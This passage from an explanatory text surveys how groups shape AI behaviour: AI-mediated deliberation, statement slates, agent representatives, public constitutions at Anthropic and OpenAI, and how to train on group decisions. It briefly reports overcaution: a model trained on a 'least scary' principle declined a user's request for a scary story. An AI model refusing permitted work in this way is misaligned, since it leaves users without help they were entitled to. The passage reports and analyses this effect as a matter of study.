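| Opinions | Each member privately writes a paragraph | Individual views |
| Drafts | A language model writes many candidate statements | Proposals from the software |
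| Simulated election | A reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule selects among them | A prediction |
| First vote | Members rank the few drafts they are shown | Real votes, under a rule the researchers chose |
| Critiques | Members privately criticise the winner; the software writes revisions and holds another simulated election | Real objections and predicted answers to them |
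| Second vote | Members rank the revisions, then compare the new winner with the old one | Real votes, under the same rule |

Members never see the drafts that lose the simulated election, so an error in the simulation can remove the compromise they would have liked best. The system uses the Schulze method, which picks any option that beats every other by a majority. If majorities run in a circle and no option does this, the method compares chains of victories by the weakest victory in each. Near-identical drafts don't split the vote, which is useful when a language model has written all of them. But if the only drafts were the three original drone replies, the Schulze method would choose A by six votes to four, even in the second town, where four members can block a proposal. A group that decides by consent would need a simulated election that checks for objections.

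### What the 2024 study found

The experiments involved 5,734 people, usually in groups of five who spent about an hour on three questions. In one experiment, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with a human mediator's, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The mediators were randomly chosen participants, not professionals, whom the researchers trained and offered a bonus for winning. Their groups could not criticise their drafts. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether they fairly summarised the opinions or included the minority's view.

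The critiques improved the statements. Groups preferred the revised version to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. People might like a text more just because they worked on it, so the researchers also compared revisions that used the critiques with revisions written without them. Groups gave higher rankings to the revisions that used the critiques.

Opinions also moved closer together. The study measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a three-to-two split has a gap of 20 points. The gap grew by about eight points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five can widen it by 40 points, so the average change is equivalent to about one person switching in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the proportion that ended up entirely on one side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members read and rated one another's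 opinions without a mediator showed no such change. But those people did not talk to each other either, so the experiment does not show that AI mediation works better than a conversation. The groups also converged when they preferred the human mediator's statement, which suggests that mediation in general may have this effect.

Majorities gained supporters in 29–32% of rounds, and minorities in 20–26%. To measure how much weight the statements gave to minority opinions, Tessler and colleagues placed each statement on a numerical scale between the two sides of the question. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. The first statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29, in proportion to their numbers, and the revised statements gave them 0.36. This is good evidence that the machine did not just side with the majority. But a position on a scale can't show whether a statement dealt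 with a particular objection. For example, a statement about drones could move towards the families' side without saying when the pilot must land.

Most participants came from an online recruitment platform. The researchers repeated the procedure with an assembly of 200 people that matched the British population in age, ethnicity, region and other traits, and found similar results. The assembly discussed nine questions over three weeks. Afterwards, 51% of its members supported making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, up from 39%, but views on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no experts, and no public body had promised to act on its statements.

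Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, propose scaling up from groups of five in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement of common ground for each table. It would then combine the statements of ten tables at a time, and finally those of the ten resulting clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which is hard when a model reads a thousand opinions at once. But a minority's objection could disappear early. If 100 residents share an objection and one of them sits at each table, all 100 statements might leave it out, and it would never reach the next level.

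### A slate of statements

Generative social choice, which Sara Fish, Paul Gölz and colleagues introduced in 2023, produces a short list of statements, called a slate, rather than a single statement for everyone. The slate should represent every sufficiently large group with a shared view.

Suppose the town wants five statements to represent 100 residents. The method assigns each statement to 20 people. The slate fails if there is a group of at least 20 people who all rate some other statement at or above a certain level, and who each rate their assigned statement below that level. If no such group exists, the slate satisfies what Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation. With $n$ people and $k$ statements, a group needs at least $n/k$ members to have this protection.

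A simple procedure achieves it. The software looks for the statement that would get the highest rating from its 20th most satisfied reader, assigns it to the 20 people who like it most, and sets them aside. It repeats this with the remaining 80 people, then 60, until it has five statements. To see why this works, suppose 20 people would all have rated some missing statement at 8 out of 10 or higher, but all rate their own statements below 8. When the procedure set aside the first of them, all 20 were still available, so it could have chosen the missing statement. It must therefore have chosen a statement that all 20 people assigned to it rated at 8 or higher. The first person set aside was one of them, which contradicts the assumption.

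The proof assumes that the software can find the best possible statement and knows how everyone would rate it. In practice, language models write the statements and predict the ratings, so the guarantee depends on how accurate those predictions are. Niclas Boehmer, Fish and Ariel Procaccia later proved guarantees that hold when the models' answers are imperfect and the slate's total length is limited.

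In a pilot about how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 participants said that a slate of five statements represented them "mostly" or "perfectly". In another pilot, on abortion policy, 84 of 100 US residents felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented. Participants gave these ratings themselves, and the results suggest that the predictions were good enough for surveys of this size. But participants could give high ratings without agreeing with one another, since one person could feel perfectly represented by a statement that another abhorred.

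A slate therefore suits a description of opinion or a list of options for a meeting, but someone would still have to decide what a chatbot with five conflicting statements about drones should tell the pilot. In the Polis example, the 20 residents in the small cluster would be enough to get a statement of their own if they could agree on one. Ten families would be too few, however strongly they felt.

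### Whether software should aim for agreement

Critics of the Habermas Machine object to its goal as well as its accuracy. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) summarises several of these criticisms. Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in discussion, and that Habermas did not want deliberation steered towards consensus. Palomo Hernández points out that the training data, the target and the method of combining opinions all build in a view of what deliberation is for. For example, the choice between the average and the lowest score determines in advance how much one unhappy member counts.

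The critics doubt that approval is the right test, so high approval ratings can't answer their objections. People may endorse a statement because it is vague, or because it leaves out the point they disagree on.

The designers' January 2026 paper, an earlier version of which dates from April 2025, does not name these critics but addresses similar worries. It defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. A statement of common ground can therefore include both what the group agrees on and what it disagrees on. The software's outputs are proposals, which people can criticise, revise and reject. A good statement about drones might be that everyone wants the families to walk undisturbed but residents disagree about whether a distant drone disturbs them. This would help a council see what it still has to settle. The paper's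 account answers the worries well as long as the group really can reject the statement. In the experiments, every discussion ended with a winning text, and no decision depended on it.

The designers also describe a trade-off that the political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma. Democratic procedures seek equal influence, wide participation and careful discussion, but improving two of these tends to damage the third. Private AI mediation lets many people contribute without having to speak in front of dominant participants, but they lose the chance to build trust and empathy with one another. Tessler and colleagues leave open whether people will accept and carry out an agreement in the long run without such relationships. They also warn that scaling up could produce short, bland statements, and that members might misstate their opinions to influence the result. *The Almost Intelligent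 Revolution* (2026) notes that some groups can be much less willing than others to accept AI mediation.

Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, put more weight on what people lose when software writes the consensus for them. They argue that meetings teach people to listen, tolerate conflict and reach a shared judgment, and that such software takes away this practice. Some facilitators describe an AI summary of a discussion as a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own work. Chwalisz and colleagues would rather have software point out that an emerging agreement leaves out a strong objection, or supply a first draft for the group to rewrite. For the council, this would mean using the software between the discussion and the decision, when members already know one another's reasons.

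Zaghouani proposes safeguards for the text itself. Each clause would link to the contributions behind it, and the software would test these links by removing a contribution and checking whether the clause changes. Every draft would include a line naming unresolved conflicts. Participants could challenge clauses that misrepresent them, and no statement would be final until people had ratified it. Nobody has yet tested the design as a whole, but it would supply much of what a record of a group decision needs, including the objections.

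### Sending an AI representative

Even private mediation takes time, because people have to write opinions and read drafts. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes Habermolt, a public website where AI agents do this for them. An agent interviews its user and saves notes about the user's views. At regular intervals, it looks for open discussions, joins those where it rates its notes as sufficient, and writes an opinion in the user's name. It can also propose a consensus statement, and it ranks everyone's proposals. The Schulze method picks the winner from the agents' rankings, so an election can take place without any person voting.

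By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents. The agents' opinions tended to resemble one another. On a measure of text similarity with a maximum of 1, opinions that agents wrote on their own averaged 0.745 within a discussion, and those they wrote after interviewing their users about the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. The interviewed users may have been unusual, and only 33 opinions were written after interviews. But agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions, so the language model may have filled gaps in the information about a person with its typical responses.

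Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a consensus statement, using two language models as judges. The site's own method best represented the agents' opinions, but its statements were vague, scoring 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. Statements from a language model given a single instruction to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. Low and colleagues conclude that a statement must give up some representativeness to be useful. The evidence for this is weak, because one judge preferred the specific statements to a standard summary in 26% of comparisons and the other in 87%. The comparison also did not include users' own judgments.

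Users can correct anything their agent writes, and a weekly email shows them one of its recent actions. Of 91 users whose agents ran on the site and had submitted opinions, only eight revised one. The others may have been satisfied, but many may never have looked. Correcting an agent's notes affects its later opinions but not its earlier ones. When someone adds a proposal, the site places it in the middle of every existing ranking until each agent ranks it.

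Low and colleagues call this continuous updating "lazy consensus". In the open-source projects that use the term, members can see a proposal and choose to let it pass, whereas a Habermolt user may not know that the discussion exists. If the town's residents sent agents to discuss drones, the council could take the winning statement to its next meeting as a draft, but it would have to ask the residents before recording the statement as their decision.

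## Constitutions written by groups

An agreed statement about drones settles only one question, but a chatbot answers thousands that the group will never meet to discuss. To influence all of those answers, the group can write a constitution for the chatbot. Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked members of the public to help with one. In each case, the company's researchers made many of the decisions that turned participants' answers into rules.

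### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe what they believe was the first language model fine-tuned on principles collected from the public. Anthropic ran the experiment in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public control of technology. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region, but it could not balance the sample by race. The researchers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because earlier trials without this filter had produced many junk answers. The filter excluded people who knew nothing about chatbots, although chatbots may affect them too.

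Participants used a modified version of Polis. The researchers supplied 21 opening statements, seven of which came from Anthropic's own constitution. Each participant had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding any. Together they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. A typical participant voted on about one in seven of these. The removed statements included one that the AI should report illegal activity, which chatbots at the time had no way to do. An AI agent with an email account could do it, so a group writing a constitution today would have to vote on that idea.

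To choose among the 275 statements, the researchers ranked them by group-informed consensus, the product of the support in each Polis cluster. One of the two clusters was nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took statements from the top of the ranking until they also had 95 ideas. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723, which a statement could reach with about 85% support in both clusters, or with about 95% in one and 76% in the other. Matching the length of Anthropic's text made the existing training method more likely to work, but it also meant that the number of ideas in the company's earlier document determined how much agreement an idea needed.

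Three researchers separately grouped similar statements, then resolved their differences by discussion. For example, participants had written that AI should be "accessible for people with disabilities", that it should be "understanding" of them, and that it should be adaptable and flexible. The researchers combined these into one principle, worded as an instruction to choose the response that best fits all these descriptions. The finished constitution had 75 principles.

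| Stage | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the public | Researchers | 1,002 US adults who knew of generative AI |
| Opening statements | Researchers | 21 examples |
| Proposals | Participants | 1,127 statements |
| Moderation | Researchers | 275 statements |
| Voting | Participants, each alone | 38,252 votes |
| Selection | A formula, with the researchers' cut-off | 95 ideas |
| Merging and rewording | Researchers | 75 principles |
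| Applying the principles | A language model | Revised replies, and labels for pairs of replies |
| Ratification | No such stage | |

Participants did not discuss the statements with one another, vote on the finished text, or see how a model would apply it. Huang and colleagues suggest adding discussion and examples of model behaviour. They avoid claiming that the result expresses the will of the American public.

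Rewording a statement could change its meaning. "AI should be respectful" describes a standard that many replies can meet, while "choose the response that is most respectful" favours the more respectful reply even when both meet that standard. Another principle was worded as an instruction to choose the response that is "least scary". When the researchers asked the trained model for a very scary story about death, it declined, whereas a model trained on Anthropic's constitution told one. The people who voted for this idea may have wanted a chatbot that doesn't frighten its users, without meaning to stop it from telling scary stories on request. They could have explained this if the researchers had shown them the two replies.

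Merging also affected how much each idea counted. Constitutional AI draws a principle at random each time it compares two replies, so a subject that appears in more principles has more influence. The researchers merged duplicates partly to avoid giving some ideas extra weight by accident. Even so, nine of the 75 principles mention truth, honesty, facts or misinformation and only one mentions privacy, a ratio that participants didn't vote on. Huang and colleagues considered drawing principles in proportion to their consensus scores instead, but a principle can be popular without being important.

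### What the public's text changed

Huang and colleagues found that about half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's, which borrowed from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The public version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility, and more often described good behaviour than bad. Most statements had a clear majority for or against them, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign of low polarisation and of common ground that could guide AI development.

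That conclusion needs some caution, because few people would vote against respect or honesty in general. Agreement was harder to find when statements forced a choice between values. One opening statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Both failed because the two clusters disagreed. The constitution therefore contains neither, and it gives a model trained on it no guidance about which value should prevail on questions such as compulsory vaccination.

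The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the human data on helpfulness. The model trained on the public constitution and the one trained on Anthropic's did about equally well on general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). Human raters found them about equally helpful but slightly preferred the model trained on Anthropic's constitution on harmlessness. Its lead of 22 Elo points was barely statistically significant and means that it would win about 53% of comparisons.

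The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a test called BBQ, which include age, race and disability. BBQ uses questions that can't be answered from the given information, such as which of two people behaved badly, to check whether a model falls back on a stereotype. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the added principle. But a model that is generally more willing to answer "can't tell" would improve on all nine dimensions at once, so the results aren't independent confirmations. The researchers also trained only one model per constitution, so the size of the effect might change if they repeated the training.

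The model trained on the public's constitution gave answers to political survey questions that were two to three percentage points less representative of every group, from very conservative to very liberal, than the other model's. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. Participants had asked for impartiality, so this may be what they wanted. It was more forthcoming on questions of fact. For example, it explained why the moon landings were real, while the other model answered that it had no view.

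Anthropic added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution, according to the Claude 3 model card released in March 2024.

### From rankings to rules at OpenAI

Anthropic's participants voted on rules and never saw the replies that would follow from them. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, judged replies without reading the rules. OpenAI wanted to compare their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

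Each participant reviewed five to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four replies and explained their ranking. Participants had to be able to read English but could write their explanations in their native language. OpenAI wrote three of the replies to cover a range of opinions and added one from its GPT-4o model. A reasoning model called the Model Spec Ranker then ranked the same replies by applying the Spec.

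The participants and the ranker agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The figure depends on more than support for the Spec. As OpenAI acknowledges, the ranker had already learned from human preference data, which probably influenced how it read the rules. Two people, or two models, could also read the same rule differently.

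OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into new rules. In one, a model looked for patterns, proposed changes to the Spec and kept those that made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the participants' answers and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported each change. The researcher could notice subtle points that the automatic method missed, such as how participants wanted a model to handle indirect signs of suicidal intent. However, the researcher's method would be too slow for a much larger survey. Staff then revised the proposals during an internal review. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

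OpenAI adopted some proposals and rejected others. One change, in the October Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), clarified that a model may write political content for an "unspecified or broad audience", regardless of the politician, party or campaign. The Spec already allowed general persuasive political content before the change, according to *Enterprise AI Analysis* (OwnYourAI, 2025), a consultancy's summary of the exercise.

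LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that many participants wanted the model to write political messages tailored to particular people, and many supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI refused the tailored messages because of the risk of large-scale political targeting, and postponed erotica until it had done more research and product work. The October Spec kept both restrictions.

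OpenAI had consulted people before. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) mentions pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. In March 2026 the company still listed collective alignment among the ways it gathers public feedback, but did not describe a new round.

*Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) makes the general criticism that stakeholders in participatory projects provide input but have no power over the model's final configuration. This applies to both companies' exercises, in which participants had, in Coyne's terms, supplied evidence but had no authority. OpenAI was fairly open about this, since it published its reasons for turning down popular proposals. Anthropic promised more in its instructions, which told participants that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab".

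### Constitutions for existing communities

The participants in both exercises were strangers with no shared institutions. The Collective Intelligence Project later offered a similar process to existing groups through the platform described in its *Community Models*. Members propose principles and vote on them in Polis, and the platform keeps those with high support in every opinion cluster. To answer a question, an existing model compares it with the constitution, drafts a reply, checks the draft against the principles and revises it. A community can therefore change a principle and see the effect at once, without paying to retrain the model.

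The platform's public library lists 22 models. Some belong to organisations, including a Moroccan business network and an institute for AI governance in Africa. Others are experiments, such as a model based on quotations from the film director Werner Herzog. The project's own account concentrates on three communities. Sri Lankan journalists wanted a model that could explain technology policy in Sinhala, Tamil and English with local examples. Nigerian social media influencers wanted one that would warn about privacy, misinformation and cultural offence, and offer local solutions before outside ones.

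The third community, the Second Life Project, consists of people who have returned from long prison sentences. Under its constitution, the model should direct users to a lawyer before a parole officer. Members knew that a therapist employed by a parole department can pass on what a client says, so the usual advice to talk to a professional could put them at risk. An outside panel would probably have missed this, and so would a survey of the general public, few of whom have been on parole.

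All three communities finished their constitutions, but members made little use of the models. The project gives no usage figures and reports no test of whether the constitutions improved the models' answers. It offers two explanations for the low use. People using a chatbot for their own purposes can tell it what they want, so a shared constitution adds little. Communities also tended to start with abstract values such as fairness, and found it harder to say what existing models got wrong.

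The project now recommends collective constitutions for systems that people can't adjust for themselves, such as a school district's AI tutor, a hospital's triage system or a court's legal software. The town's chatbot is such a system. A visitor can ask it for a shorter answer, but the families in the memorial procession can't change what it tells drone pilots. The project also suggests starting with specific failures. The town could collect the ten worst answers its chatbot has given and ask residents what was wrong with them.

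### Why good principles can make a poor list

Software can also extract principles from comments that people have already written. *Inverse Constitutional AI*, a method developed by Arduin Findeis and colleagues, instead uses a language model to guess the principles behind people's choices between replies. But several principles can explain one choice. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, give the example of a user who writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" A short reply asks the user to rephrase the concern in English. A longer one asks what the two strange words mean. One person preferred the longer reply because the short one sounded dismissive, but a model given only the choice might infer that people like detail.

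Grounded Constitutional AI builds a constitution from the reasons people give for preferring one answer to another. A language model rewrites each reason as a general principle, groups similar principles and summarises each group. The method keeps the principles that best predict people's choices. It also adds principles from a survey in which people described how AI should behave in general, because some important concerns, such as discrimination, seldom come up in ordinary conversations.

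Bell and colleagues used each method to make a constitution of ten principles. Of 51 people who read both in full, 41 preferred the grounded one for their own use and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. Another 50 people rated principles from both constitutions one at a time, without knowing which constitution each came from. On all nine questions, including whether people agreed with the principle and whether it was clear, the grounded principles had slightly lower average ratings, although most of the differences were not statistically significant.

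This may be because nearly every principle in the unpopular list concerns clear, detailed answers. Each is hard to object to, but together the ten principles leave out honesty, fairness and harm. The grounded list covers several of these. Its advantage may therefore come more from the extra survey data than from the use of people's reasons, since the comparison changed both at once. The result still matters for any group that approves principles individually, because members could like each principle but still dislike the constitution as a whole.

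Bell and colleagues stress that their method produces only candidates. Its scores come from software, and the people whose comments it used have never seen the principles. The researchers want stakeholders to discuss and ratify a constitution before a developer trains a model on it, but they leave the design of a fair ratification process to future work.

### Choosing principles as multi-winner voting

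Social choice theorists study a closely related problem called multi-winner voting, in which voters elect a committee of a fixed size. Suppose the town wants to choose five principles for its chatbot from ten candidates. Sixty residents approve the five about welcoming visitors, and the other 40 approve the five about protecting the families' ceremonies. If the town takes the five with the most votes, all five will be about visitors. If it uses group-informed consensus and Polis puts the two factions in separate clusters, every candidate will score close to zero, and a threshold like the one Huang and colleagues used would reject them all.

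Proportional approval voting, which the Danish astronomer Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895, divides the list between the factions. If resident $i$ approves $a_i$ of the principles on a list, the list's score is

$$\sum_i \left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{a_i}\right)$$

Each list of principles earns 1 point for the first principle a resident approves, 1/2 point for the second and 1/3 point for the third. The list with the highest total across all residents wins.

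| Principles on the list | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 for visitors | 137 | 0 | 137 |
| 4 for visitors, 1 for ceremonies | 125 | 40 | 165 |
| 3 for visitors, 2 for ceremonies | 110 | 60 | 170 |
| 2 for visitors, 3 for ceremonies | 90 | 73 | 163 |

The list with three principles for visitors and two for ceremonies wins, which matches the factions' shares of the population. Like the slates of statements in generative social choice, this method guarantees some representation to every large enough group with a common view. *Beyond Preferences* uses a related idea to group survey answers, so that a minority's concerns get their own cluster. But it then picks the clusters whose answers are worded most alike, so a small group's cluster may be dropped.

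Committee members share power by voting on each question, but a principle's influence depends on how the model uses the list. If training draws one principle at random for each comparison, the two ceremony principles will be used in about 40% of comparisons, so the families' supporters get roughly their share of influence. If the model treats each principle as a binding rule, one principle that keeps the ceremony's words private is enough to protect them, and a second adds little. A group should therefore know how the developer will apply the list before choosing how to vote on it.

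Residents may also approve a principle only in combination with another. Someone might accept "help visitors film the procession" only if the constitution also says "tell them to ask the families first". Voting on each principle separately can't express this, and because the principles are linked, it can also produce contradictory results. The town could use Thiele's method to produce two or three draft constitutions, let residents amend them at a meeting, and then hold a vote between the complete texts. That vote would test how the principles work together, which Bell and colleagues found to matter.

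### The same principles, different labels

Even a ratified list leaves open what happens when its principles conflict. Huang and colleagues did not set any priorities, so the choice fell to the model. For example, three principles in their public constitution favour, respectively, the response that is most helpful to the user, the one that is most respectful, and the one that is most respectful of human autonomy. A drone pilot asks the town's chatbot for help. Reply A explains where to launch, and reply B adds a request to land when the band stops playing. If a model judges that A is more helpful and leaves the pilot more freedom, but that B is more respectful because it considers the families, the principles favour different replies.

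| How the developer applies the principles | Label |
|---|---|
| Draw one at random for each comparison | A two-thirds of the time, B one-third |
| Let each principle cast a vote | A every time |
| Put respect first and use the others to break ties | B every time |
| Ask a model to weigh all three together | Depends on the model |

All four developers could truthfully say that they had trained the chatbot on the residents' constitution. Drawing principles at random treats the conflict as if it were a matter of chance, much as standard reward training treats a divided council. Ordering the principles settles the conflict, but somebody has to choose the order, and that choice can matter more than the wording.

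A single principle can also be ambiguous. "Most respectful" might mean polite to the pilot or considerate of the families. OpenAI had this problem with its ranker and gave the example of a rule that the model should generally fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum". Different interpretations of that rule produce different rankings, and OpenAI warns that its results could change if a different model did the ranking. If a developer replaces the model that applies a community's constitution, the labels may change even though the text stays the same.

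*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how OpenAI sets priorities explicitly, using a "chain of command" that gives each rule and instruction a level of authority. A user can't override the rule against helping to make a bomb, but can override the default against insults by asking the model to roast them. The company wants its rules to "sharpen disagreements, not hide them behind agreeable language", and reports that its staff often reach real consensus once they have written down a trade-off precisely. The town council could also set explicit priorities by asking members to rank respect for the families against help for visitors, but members may give different answers for drones, filming and parking.

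### Adding decided cases

A group can deal with such differences by recording how its principles apply to particular cases. OpenAI's Spec already pairs many rules with a short prompt, an acceptable reply and often an unacceptable one. One rule forbids messages designed to manipulate the political views of specific people, but it doesn't make clear what the model should do if a man asks it to change his own view of a candidate and mentions that he is 41 and has two daughters. In the Spec's example, the model gives him relevant facts and general arguments for the other candidate but does not tailor its persuasion to him. According to the accompanying note, doing so would let anyone get a tailored message by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

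OpenAI compares this to the relationship between a written constitution and case law. In *Case Repositories* (2023), K. J. Kevin Feng and colleagues proposed building a collection of cases with the public. Developers would gather real questions in a field such as legal advice, and experts would identify which details matter, for instance whether the user faces a deadline. A language model would vary those details to create new cases, and members of the public would judge and improve the replies. Huang and colleagues describe this work as a promising addition to their own method, because people may agree on a principle but disagree on how to apply it.

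The town council's drone decision could serve as a case of this kind. Suppose a visitor asks whether they may play music from a loudspeaker during the procession. The constitution's principle of respect doesn't settle the matter. The drone case gives the chatbot more guidance, because the council recorded that families should be able to walk without a drone overhead. That objection applies even more strongly to the loudspeaker if it was about noise, but hardly at all if it was about being watched from above. The council can clear this up by deciding one more case, a silent camera on a pole, and recording its reasons.

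Cases also have weaknesses. Whoever selects them decides which problems the model will be good at, and a vivid case can have too much influence on dissimilar ones. In Chen and Zhang's experiment, discussion groups wrote guidelines for particular comments, and these guidelines sometimes worked badly for other comments. As decisions accumulate, some will conflict, so a community would need to keep the power to overrule old decisions and to say whether a newer one replaces an older one. Principles remain useful for questions unlike any the group has decided, and for testing whether its decisions are consistent.

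### Who should write the constitution

In *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that AI systems exercise a kind of authority as they enter fields such as healthcare, education and law, and that the people subject to it need good reason to accept it as legitimate. Publishing a company's principles makes the system's values easier to examine, but it doesn't explain individual decisions or make the principles the public's own. Abiri proposes that citizens deliberate on an AI constitution together. "AI courts" would apply it to disputed cases, and developers would use the rulings in training, so that the public could follow and criticise how general principles turn into behaviour.

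Abiri's proposal gives citizens control of the stages that researchers controlled in the Anthropic and OpenAI exercises. But a chatbot with users in a hundred countries has no single public, and citizens of one country have no obvious right to write rules for the rest. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) also points out that a collective constitution involves a kind of majority rule, because the chosen principles govern the model even for users who rejected them. A constitution written by a company binds dissenting users in the same way, however, and gives them no vote. Abiri's argument is most convincing for systems that a public body runs for a defined population, like the court and school systems that the Collective Intelligence Project has in mind. It is weaker for a personal assistant that users can instruct themselves.

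Company staff wrote the best-known constitutions now in force. At OpenAI, any employee can propose changes to the Model Spec, dozens have contributed text, and staff from several departments approve the final version. OpenAI says public comments have led to many changes. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, is the primary author of the constitution the company published in January 2026. Neither company put its text to a public vote.

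The companies give several reasons for keeping the final say. OpenAI's participants considered one prompt at a time, and the company argues that some dangers appear only when millions of people use a model. One persuasive letter to a neighbour may be harmless, but a service that writes a different letter to every voter could distort an election. Participants also had no way to judge whether a rule was practical or whether the model could reliably recognise a user's intent, both of which reviewers considered. Changes to the most important rules face the most resistance. Anthropic's constitution adds that current laws and norms make the company responsible for how it trains and oversees Claude.

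These are good reasons to let a company refuse a rule, but weaker reasons to let it decide which statements count as duplicates, how much support a principle needs or what a participant meant, because the participants are better placed to answer at least the last of these. OpenAI's argument about scale also doesn't apply to everything, since some choices, such as how a town's chatbot describes a local ceremony, are unlikely to endanger an election.

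For the town, the developer could publish its fixed limits before residents begin, for instance that the chatbot must not lie or help anyone commit a crime. Residents would write and order the principles within those limits, decide a set of test cases and vote on the complete text. If the developer could not accept a clause, it would send the clause back with its reasons and let the residents redraft it. This would take longer than letting a researcher fix the wording, but the residents would have approved every line that went into training.

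## Training on group decisions and testing the result

After residents have approved principles and decided some cases, the developer still has to train the chatbot to follow them. The council's record on drones includes the adopted reply and the reasons and objections residents gave, and a training method can use all of this or almost none of it.

### Five ways to train on a decision

| Training target | What it keeps | What it loses | Data it needs |
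|---|---|---|---|
| One label per decision | The adopted reply beat the rejected ones | Reasons, conditions, dissent | Usually thousands of decisions |
| A label weighted by support | How divided the members were | The decision's finality, and the reasons | As many decisions, each with a vote count |
| A rule the model must not break | The decision's binding force | Exceptions that nobody wrote down | One decision, plus many test prompts |
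| A written principle with cases | Reasons, and where one case differs from another | Certainty about how the model will apply them | A few principles and perhaps dozens of cases |
| A separate model or adapter | What sets this community apart | Much of what other communities' data could teach | Usually hundreds of examples or more |

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the main model unchanged, so one chatbot can load a different adapter for each town.

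Weighting a label by vote share can undo the group's decision. Suppose a council that decides by majority adopts a reply by six votes to four, and the developer records this as a 60% preference. If the starting model gave the two replies equally often, a model tuned at a strength of 1 would give the losing reply in 40% of conversations, and one tuned at a strength of 5 would give it in 12%. How often the chatbot follows the council would depend on a technical setting that the council never discussed. The developer could instead record a clear win and use the vote share only to decide how much the example counts when examples conflict. A group that decides by consent has no obvious share to record, because some members accept a proposal without liking it.

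A rule suits decisions that a single failure would defeat, such as keeping the words of the families' ceremony private. If the developer merely subtracts 2 from the reward of any reply that reveals the words, a reply that gains 3 by pleasing the visitor still comes out ahead. A rule restricts the policy $\pi$ itself:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(y \text{ breaks the rule}) \le \varepsilon$$

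with $\varepsilon$ close to zero. The developer also needs a way to detect violations. If 1,000 replies would have revealed the words and the detector misses 1% of them, ten get through.

A principle with cases keeps the most information from the record, since the council's reasons can guide replies about loudspeakers as well as drones. It also depends most on how the model interprets the text. A developer can combine several targets, such as a rule for the ceremony's words, cases for drones and an adapter for the town's local knowledge.

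### One decision is one observation

A developer who is used to counting raters might store one label for each member who took part. If a residents' association with 200 members adopted a reply, the dataset would gain 200 identical labels. By the formula for correlated raters, 200 labels with a correlation of 1 carry only as much information as one independent observation.

The copies make a reward model more confident in the adopted reply. Suppose training includes a mild penalty on large scores, equal to half the square of the gap between the two replies' scores. With one label, the best-fitting gap is 0.40, and the predicted chance that the adopted reply wins is 60%. With 200 copies, the gap is 3.91 and the predicted chance is 98%. That confidence might be reasonable if 200 groups had separately reached the same decision.

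Copying also lets large groups dominate. Suppose the association makes three decisions in a year and the ten-member town council makes 40.

| Way of counting | Association | Council | Association's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label per member per decision | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| One label per decision | 3 | 40 | 7% |
| Equal total weight per group | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Counting each decision once removes the error, but a group that meets every week still has more influence than one that meets every spring. The developer can correct for this by giving each group $g$ a weight $w_g$ and dividing it among the group's $D_g$ decisions. If $\ell_{g,d}$ is the penalty for getting decision $d$ wrong, training minimizes

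$$L = \sum_g \frac{w_g}{D_g} \sum_{d=1}^{D_g} \ell_{g,d}$$

Perhaps the association should count for more, because its decisions affect more people. That is a judgment about authority, and people can dispute it more easily if the developer publishes it as a weight.

Copies of a decision can also make a test unreliable. If some are in the training data and others are in the test set, a model can score well by repeating the answer it was trained on. The developer should keep all copies and paraphrases of a decision in the same set.

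### Reinforcement learning from collective human feedback

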